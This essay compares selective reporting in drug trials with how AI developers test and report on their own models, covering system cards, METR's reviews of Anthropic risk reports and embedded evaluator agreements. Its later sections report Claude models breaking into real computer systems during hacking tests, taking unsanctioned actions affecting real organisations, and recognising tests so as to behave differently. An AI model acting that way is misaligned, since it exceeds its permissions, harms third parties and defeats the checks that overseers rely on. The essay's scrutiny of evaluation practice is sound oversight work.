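A company and a regulator could reasonably differ on several points in the article. The trial randomised 97 patients, but the main analysis included only 80. An independent assessor, who didn't know which drug anyone was taking, reviewed the records from before treatment and decided that 16 of the other 17 were not depressed enough and that one did not have major depression as their main diagnosis. According to the article, the company had planned these exclusions in advance. Such a check makes sense because clinics that want to recruit patients may exaggerate how ill they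 are.

The exclusions removed 5 of the 48 patients on Auvelity and 12 of the 49 on bupropion. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the imbalance isn't evidence of misconduct. But the groups in the main analysis are no longer quite the ones that randomisation created. An intention-to-treat analysis of all 97 patients would have avoided this problem, but the article's main results don't include one.

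The main result also looks more certain than it should. At week 6, the confidence interval for Auvelity's advantage ran from 1.1 to 9.3 points, a width of 8.2. For the primary outcome, the average over five visits, it ran from 3.1 to 6.8, a width of 3.7. Averaging five unrelated measurements would narrow the interval by that much, because 8.2/√5 is about 3.7. But five scores from the same patient are closely related, since someone who is very depressed in week 3 will probably still be depressed in week 4. If the later scores added no new information, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 9.0. Even that extreme case excludes zero, so this flaw alone can't turn the published result negative.

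The statistical analysis plan, with proof of its date, would settle the argument. Axsome had given the clinics a protocol that presented ASCEND as a safety study with exploratory measures of benefit. It kept the main analysis in a separate plan that the clinics did not see, so that knowing what the company hoped to find wouldn't influence their staff. This may well have been sensible, but an outsider who compared that protocol with the article would see what looked like outcome switching. The trial was on ClinicalTrials.gov, but a registry entry need not specify which patients will count towards the main result.

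The FDA approved the drug despite its reported verdict on ASCEND. According to CenterWatch, a website about clinical trials, the approval relied on a placebo-controlled trial called GEMINI, with ASCEND as part of the confirmatory evidence. Both accounts could be correct, because a regulator can decide that a trial failed by its own standards and still treat it as some support for a drug that succeeded in another trial. Doctors would not have learned of that distinction from the journal. When the drug was new, *Meet the newest antidepressant* (Middleton, 2022) told family doctors that the FDA had approved it on promising data from both trials.

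The FDA objected to a print advertisement claiming that another drug, Auvelity, improved anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that often comes with depression. Lower in the advertisement, the company admitted that the analysis was unplanned and that the results "could have occurred at random". The FDA said this did not correct the misleading claim. By that standard, putting the failed desvenlafaxine results on the fifth page wouldn't be enough either.

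Kennedy could check ASCEND only because the FDA releases its reviews of approved drugs. But the journal published the article in May 2022, and the letter came four years later, after someone had spent 200 hours on the documents.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for compulsory posting of results. Researchers have compared registry entries with journal articles on the same trials and found that the entries include more of the serious harms. Because each comparison is within a single trial, changes in drugs, patients or medical care can't explain the difference. The comparisons show that posting makes the information available, but not that doctors look at it, and the rule has no effect on trials whose sponsors ignore it.

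Registration ranks second. Before-and-after studies in two different fields both found a large change in the expected direction. But neither study can separate the effect of registration from that of other changes in the same years, and the study of company trials is based on four drugs. Registration also doesn't stop companies from choosing trial designs that favour their own products.

The third measure is the release of clinical study reports, which researchers have used to find missing deaths, miscoded suicide attempts and filters that weren't in the protocol. This is good evidence that outsiders can catch misreporting when they have the reports, but it doesn't show that companies misreport less because outsiders might check.

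Access to patient-level data allows the most thorough check, but few teams can spare the time it takes. In Study 329, most of the information that changed the count of suicidal patients was already in the study report. Releasing patient-level data as well as the reports does help with individual trials, but researchers have not shown that it improves the published record as a whole.

There is weaker evidence that standards for reporting harms reduced the bias. Fifteen years after the CONSORT recommendations on harms, most trial articles in leading medical journals still left out some of the adverse events collected. Reporting might have been worse without the recommendations, but voluntary guidance has not solved the problem.

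The publication of rejection letters ranks last only because it is too new to have a track record. It could fill an important gap, since companies probably have the least reason to publish trials of rejected drugs.

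## What is known about AI developers' tests of their own models

No American law requires an AI developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model. Outsiders therefore can't check what the developer publishes against an official file, like the one the FDA keeps on a drug. Nearly everything they know about safety tests comes from the developers or from a few organisations that the developers have given access.

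Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have published long accounts of their own models' faults and given outsiders some access to internal records. Developers that do neither may report their tests better or worse than these two, and there is little way to find out.

### How a developer tests a model

Before releasing a model, the developer's staff decide which dangers to look for, choose or build the tests, run most of them and write up the results in a *system card*, a report published with the model. They usually test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or break into computers. They also look for *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also publishes a broader argument about the danger from its models, including some it has not released. The latest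 is its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a typical hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and ran the test 43 times. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, which makes sense because the testers want to know what the model could do if a determined attacker got past them.

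Someone has to decide how many attempts to allow a model, which tools to give it and what success rate to call dangerous. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One developer could report from the same results that the model usually fails, and another that it can do the task.

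The version that testers get also matters. Developers save *checkpoints*, copies of a model at different stages of its training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for months. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, argues that tests at that stage could not have caught a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

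Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside the companies, but OpenAI's experience supports the argument. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests.

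A model may also recognise that it is in a test. If it behaves well because it has noticed the test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave in actual use. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that this awareness might weaken the tests for misalignment. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

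Readers of a system card mostly see scores, summaries and selected examples. The full records of what the model did in each run usually stay inside the company, along with details of the training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive.

### What the law and the companies' promises require

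California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The act forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

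The act does not list the tests a company must run, and it calls for summaries written by the company. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a fuller report on each model. The public may see a summary of that report at most.

In September 2026 several American companies also made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before it is settled what they should check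 against. Neither deadline concerns what the auditors will publish.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-known case of selective reporting in AI involved a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, and the site ranked models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

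Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if none of the scores was manipulated. If the 27 versions were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead may be real. The inflation also fades if the site collects enough new votes after the release.

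The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024. They said it made no sense to show scores for models that nobody else could try, but that they would change how the site chose which models to show. Since then, disputes over developers' safety claims have become more important than disputes over their rankings. Outsiders have also been able to compare a few of those claims with evidence the companies withheld.

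### A missing survey answer counted as a "no"

There is very little direct evidence of selective reporting in safety tests. Nobody seems to have made a count for AI like the one Turner and colleagues made for antidepressant trials. The handful of existing reviews are mostly by METR and mostly of Anthropic, and they can't show how common any problem is across the industry.

METR (2026) found one clear error in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, where the summary of a survey counted one missing response as a negative one. The survey, which covered how people used Claude Opus 4.6, was part of Anthropic's evidence for its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development in any field. If a negative answer meant that the model could not do the work, which seems likely, the mistake favoured the company's conclusion.

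One miscounted answer looks more like carelessness than concealment, and METR's other criticisms were more serious. The survey was small, and its questions were too coarse and badly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

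METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR published its original review together with an updated one, which anticipated corrections by Anthropic.

Anthropic had also left material out of the public version of its separate report on sabotage. METR received a version with five more passages (METR, 2026).

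### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). On 20 October, METR published its assessment of the report's section on this risk, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

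The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic had relied on all three, arguing that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

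Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result means little if the same method would probably have produced it even if the risk were higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a test always passes safe models. If the test also passes 70% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 7%. If it passes just 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%.

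The reviewers had read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the closest the AI evidence comes to the comparisons of journal articles with unpublished trial reports, since people who saw the fuller account were less reassured. It does not show why Anthropic withheld the examples. Anthropic may have had a good reason, because details of what the monitoring missed could help someone evade it.

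METR's review was itself limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered METR wider access. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to its feedback but did not change any conclusions. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it let such a critical review appear.

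The main reason for reassurance is a model's limited abilities, which may protect people only until the company trains a more capable one.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

On 5 November METR published a second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company this time, from 12 August to 29 October, put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models free of charge.

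Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

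The work also let METR compare the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

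The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess, and with its view of which way that guess was likely to be wrong. But it made a very uncertain estimate sound like a limit that the company knew it had not reached. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

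Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

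Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is credible because the study was about what speeds up AI research. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that embarrassed it, and only someone who had seen the evidence could tell the difference. Redactions had mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

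### What outside evaluators may see and publish

For most of 2026, the companies could decide whether an outside evaluation was published. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Anthropic had similar power through its veto over the October review.

The newer agreements place evaluators inside the companies and give them firmer rights to publish. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access of the same kind in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

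| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
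| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, on released models only |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

The Apollo agreement restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI engineer tells an assessor that staff have been ignoring warnings from a monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right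 to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's plan to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and other misbehaviour, and discloses the restrictions on that work. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish anything about such models. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the models that Apollo thinks outsiders most need to examine. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

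OpenAI's other two assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

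Critics say the OpenAI programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

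Anthropic's terms are more generous, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough to use them well. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

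The point about authority is hard to dispute, since METR cannot stop a release and needs the company's consent for access. The social ties are also a reasonable worry, although METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in its May, October and November reviews, which an evaluator captured by the company would probably not do. In all three reviews, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, and outsiders lack the evidence to judge whether a less friendly evaluator would have reached the same conclusion.

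### Unflattering findings that developers published themselves

Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its *classifiers*, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several other disclosures, including that the company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and had at one point let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources.

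An alarming result can also be good publicity, because it suggests that a model is powerful. But publicity can't explain why a company would admit to an eleven-month gap in its own filters. The admissions are evidence that developers don't hide everything embarrassing, but they don't show how many other problems the companies found and didn't disclose.

The most detailed disclosures concern hacking tests that went wrong. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 of its own transcripts, so it could probably have kept quiet about them for some time.

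In the separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic published a long analysis of the case in October, but AISI had already made the case public on 4 August, so the analysis is weaker evidence of the company's willingness to volunteer bad news.

Anthropic's account of the incidents changed. It told Congress that they were best understood as a result of the configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) blamed poor operational security but also two faults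 in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Members of Congress who read only the letter would have thought that better network settings would solve the problem.

The first public count of three incidents was also too low, and might not have been corrected without an outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the original search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR for the review, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

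Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It was far more thorough than the earlier one, but it relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of other Claude models, so it could have missed any misconduct that Claude does not recognise.

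## Where the comparison between drug trials and AI evaluations holds and where it fails

There is little direct evidence on selective reporting in AI safety tests, so people deciding how far to trust a system card often turn to the longer history of drug trials. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed procedure for planning and reporting AI tests, Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that drug companies' incentives led to a culture of burying or playing down side effects, and that similar incentives could have the same effect in AI.

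The argument runs as follows:

1. AI developers control the safety tests of their own models.
2. They gain when the results look favourable.
3. Drug companies with the same control and the same interest distorted what they reported.
4. We should therefore expect AI developers to distort their reports too.

### What developers control and what they gain

AI developers control most of the testing of their models, and even the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI need the company's consent. Unlike drug companies, developers don't have to send a regulator their test plans and raw data, which gives them more control. But they have less control than drug companies after release, when anyone can test the model.

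Drug companies have a clearer interest in favourable safety results than AI developers do. A drug company gains nothing by finding that its painkiller causes heart attacks, but an AI developer may gain by finding that its model can break into computer networks, because the same result shows that the model is powerful. The developer may therefore have reason to overstate or understate a hacking score. Tests for misalignment are closer to the drug case, since hardly any customer wants a model that ignores instructions.

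Developers also need accurate results for their own use, because their staff often work with a model for months before its release. Drug companies seem to have had a similar reason for caution in animal studies of statins, where an error that made a drug look better than it was would have cost them a lot of money later. Some developers have acted on unfavorable results. OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

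A company can want honest tests and still publish a flattering account of them, so bias is more likely to arise when it writes the public report than when it runs the tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to disclose selectively. It also describes "safetywashing", in which a company publishes information or meets formal targets that make its model look safer without making it much safer.

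Critics also have incentives, since a researcher who publishes a new way to defeat a model's safeguards benefits when the attack works. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety tests, therefore warns against treating either attack papers or developers' reports as a complete and unbiased record.

### How much of the drug evidence carries over

The claim about drug companies is well supported for benefits, at least with psychiatric drugs. But an AI safety report is mainly about harms, and comparisons of sponsored and independent trials are inconclusive on harms. Vioxx and Study 329 show how badly a company-controlled account can mislead readers, but two notorious cases aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

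The statin trials showed little sign of bias. They may be a better guide to some AI tests, because a computer can check whether a model retrieved a protected file as objectively as a laboratory can measure cholesterol. Judging whether a model meant to deceive someone is more like scoring depression, so the drug evidence gives more reason to worry about bias in reports on a model's motives than in reports on its hacking skills.

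The comparison justifies suspicion of AI developers' tests of their own models, but it can't be used to estimate the size of any bias. Journal articles exaggerated the benefit of older antidepressants by about a third, and readers should not apply the same correction to the results in a system card.

### Five ways to distort a result

Each of the main methods in the drug cases has a possible counterpart in AI testing.

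| In drug trials | In AI tests | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing when to stop counting events | Choosing which version of the model to test | They usually can't match the tested version to the one in use |
| Coding a suicide attempt as "emotional lability" | Defining incidents or danger thresholds so that bad results don't count | Anthropic has revised its explanation of one set of incidents; developers seldom justify thresholds |
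| Switching outcomes | Choosing the important tests after seeing the scores | They can't check without a dated plan |
| Leaving trials unpublished | Leaving private runs out of the report | Companies did this on a popularity leaderboard; for safety tests it is merely possible |
| Using a weak comparator | Using a convenient baseline, or making little effort to draw out the model's abilities | It is possible, and they can partly check it on released models |

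*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether the model a company tests can be linked to the model its customers use. It covered nine companies that let other firms' software use their models over the internet. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the tested version. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", a label that can cover several successive versions. Customers can select dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify which of these produced the results.

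Poor labelling doesn't show that a company picked a flattering version. For some dangerous abilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal versions of its model, including some without safeguards. That makes the model look more dangerous, whereas the early cut-off date in the VIGOR article made Vioxx look safer. Abraham and Bucknall had one person do the scoring and another check the evidence. They also relied on public information, so they may have missed safeguards inside the companies.

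A danger threshold raises the same problem as a coding dictionary, because someone has to decide what counts. When a developer reports that outside testers found its model gave no worrying help with weapons, it almost never publishes the testers' procedure or the reasons for its threshold, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Readers then can't tell whether the model scored far below the threshold or the company set the threshold just above the model's score.

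Anthropic first attributed its models' break-ins to a configuration mistake, which is the closest parallel in AI to a miscoded adverse event in a drug trial. Like the label "intercurrent illness" in Study 329, this explanation drew attention away from a more worrying cause. But about a month after disclosing the incidents, Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, while a corrected account of the suicidal patients in Study 329 took 14 years to appear.

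Choosing tests after seeing the scores could make a dangerous model much more likely to appear safe. Suppose such a model has a 30% chance of getting a reassuring score on any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one will be reassuring is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the developer can then decide that this test matters most. Real tests overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 30%.

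Carro and colleagues found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the company chose its tests or whether it ran others. Critics caught the switched outcomes in Study 329 by comparing the article with the protocol. Readers of a system card usually have no protocol to compare it with, so they can't tell whether the company switched outcomes.

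The clearest AI example of unpublished results is still Meta's private testing on a popularity leaderboard. With safety tests, outsiders sometimes learn that results exist without seeing them. *EvalCards* (2025) found that the blog post announcing Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 described a review by the company's safety committee but gave no concrete findings. The unpublished findings may have been entirely reassuring.

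Private test runs are probably far more common in AI than unpublished trials are in medicine, because they are so cheap. A late-stage company drug trial costs millions of dollars and involves hundreds of patients and doctors, any of whom could mention that it took place. A developer can repeat an AI test overnight without anyone outside the company knowing. Most repeats must be routine, such as rerunning a test after fixing a fault in it, which makes the misleading ones harder to identify.

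The choice of baseline works differently in a safety test, where a new model looks safer if it is compared with something already dangerous. Suppose that 10% of untrained people can complete a risky laboratory task without AI, 25% can with last year's model and 30% can with the new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with no AI, but only five compared with last year's model. A developer could truthfully report either figure. Rival companies similarly made their own drugs look safer by comparing them with high doses of risperidone.

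Poor comparisons are common in AI research, though they aren't necessarily deliberate. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work showing that differences in how researchers measure attacks on models often explain the differences they report.

A developer could also make a model look harmless by giving it few attempts, poor tools or badly written instructions. Outsiders can try harder with a released model, but its safeguards may prevent them from learning what it could do without safeguards. Models with downloadable weights are easier to examine because researchers can remove the safeguards. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that outsiders may have found many faults in a model simply because they could test it more thoroughly.

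### Checking a drug company and checking an AI developer

Turner and colleagues could expose the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a list of them. No comparable list of AI safety tests exists, so no one can calculate what share of the results is missing. This is the main reason AI developers are harder to check than drug companies.

Most AI tests also lack a control group, but that matters less. Patients have heart attacks whether or not they take a drug, so researchers need a placebo group to find out whether the drug causes more of them. If a model breaks into a simulated network, researchers can attribute the break-in to the model without a control group. They do need one to measure how much a model helps people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, keeping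 all other conditions identical, and flagging any support researchers receive from the company whose product they are testing.

AI tests have a large advantage over drug trials because they are easier to repeat. No one can go back and give the Vioxx patients a placebo instead, but an outsider can run the same test on a released model thousands of times. Repetition also makes it easier to detect rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 100,000 runs, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3 in 100,000, whereas a trial that finds no cases of a harm in 1,000 patients can only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. Even a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

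Companies can limit this advantage through their terms of use. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either banned benchmarking or restricted competitors' use in ways that could cover it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause restricting competitors' use, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that a company would treat a university the same way, but a cautious researcher might still hesitate.

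Outsiders can't repeat a company's tests of models that it uses only internally. They are in the same position as the doctors who read the VIGOR article, except that no regulator has the full data.

Released models can also change after the tests. A pill approved in 2020 should contain the same substance today, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that in Britain and the European Union a company needs new approval for major changes to a medicine. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to a succession of models, with ten documented releases in 19 months, so a safety test of the first release may reveal little about the tenth. A company can also change a model's instructions or filters without changing the model itself.

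This problem can be partly solved. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version in use is the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a model be tested again when its abilities change significantly, and that developers log changes to its filters and instructions. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in the public interest.

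A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a patient in a drug trial can't choose to delay a heart attack until the trial ends. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now do this and that reliable testing before release has become harder. Repeating the test doesn't help much, even if an outsider runs it, because 100,000 good results may only show that the model recognised the test every time. Full access to the developer's records wouldn't solve this either. Vioxx and Study 329 were mostly failures to report what the trials had found, but a model that behaves differently during tests can mislead even an honest developer.

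### Should a regulator have to approve AI models?

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called for an approval system for AI like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to IT之家, he said that convincing the FDA that a drug is safe costs around a billion dollars and that AI companies should face at least a comparable requirement.

Supporters of requiring approval argue that it forces companies to find out whether their products are safe. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator made companies study them. The institute adds that large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense but can't ignore a rule that keeps a product off the market.

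The early history of drug regulation supports this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, recounts how an American company sold a liquid antibacterial drug in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, though nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. The drug contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

Under the proposal, which borrows mainly from aircraft certification, a developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the developer would plan tests to meet them. The developer would run the tests after training. Because both sides would know the tests before the results, the developer couldn't switch them afterwards without the regulator noticing.

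*Certified Safe* also identifies serious obstacles. A company might use an unapproved model internally, and no one yet has a complete list of what a safe model must do, or reliable tests for each requirement. The FDA can ask whether a drug lowers blood pressure without causing too many strokes, but a regulator can't easily list everything a general-purpose model might do.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised similar doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms. They still thought better tests and experience with other rules could make approval more workable. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that an approval scheme for AI could be more flexible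 than earlier ones while giving developers legal safeguards.

In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to drug approval. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) called the comparison "fundamentally misplaced". Castro argues that models are information products, closer to speech than to pills, and that approval would let politicians delay the products of companies they disliked. Castro also argues that American developers would bear the cost while people downloaded foreign models.

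The comparison with speech is more apt for a model that writes essays than for one that breaks into networks. The point about foreign models is stronger, because a government can stop unapproved pills at the border far more easily than it can stop a download.

Speed is another difficulty. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that many models last only 10 to 15 months before being replaced. The FDA takes six to ten months to review a drug application, so a review of that length would take up 40% to 100% of such a model's life. But AI tests are much quicker than trials on patients, so a regulator might not need as long.

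Later events complicated the case against approval. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the White House used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it shut the models down for weeks. Cato objects that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but argues that a formal process would at least provide public reasons and a chance to appeal.

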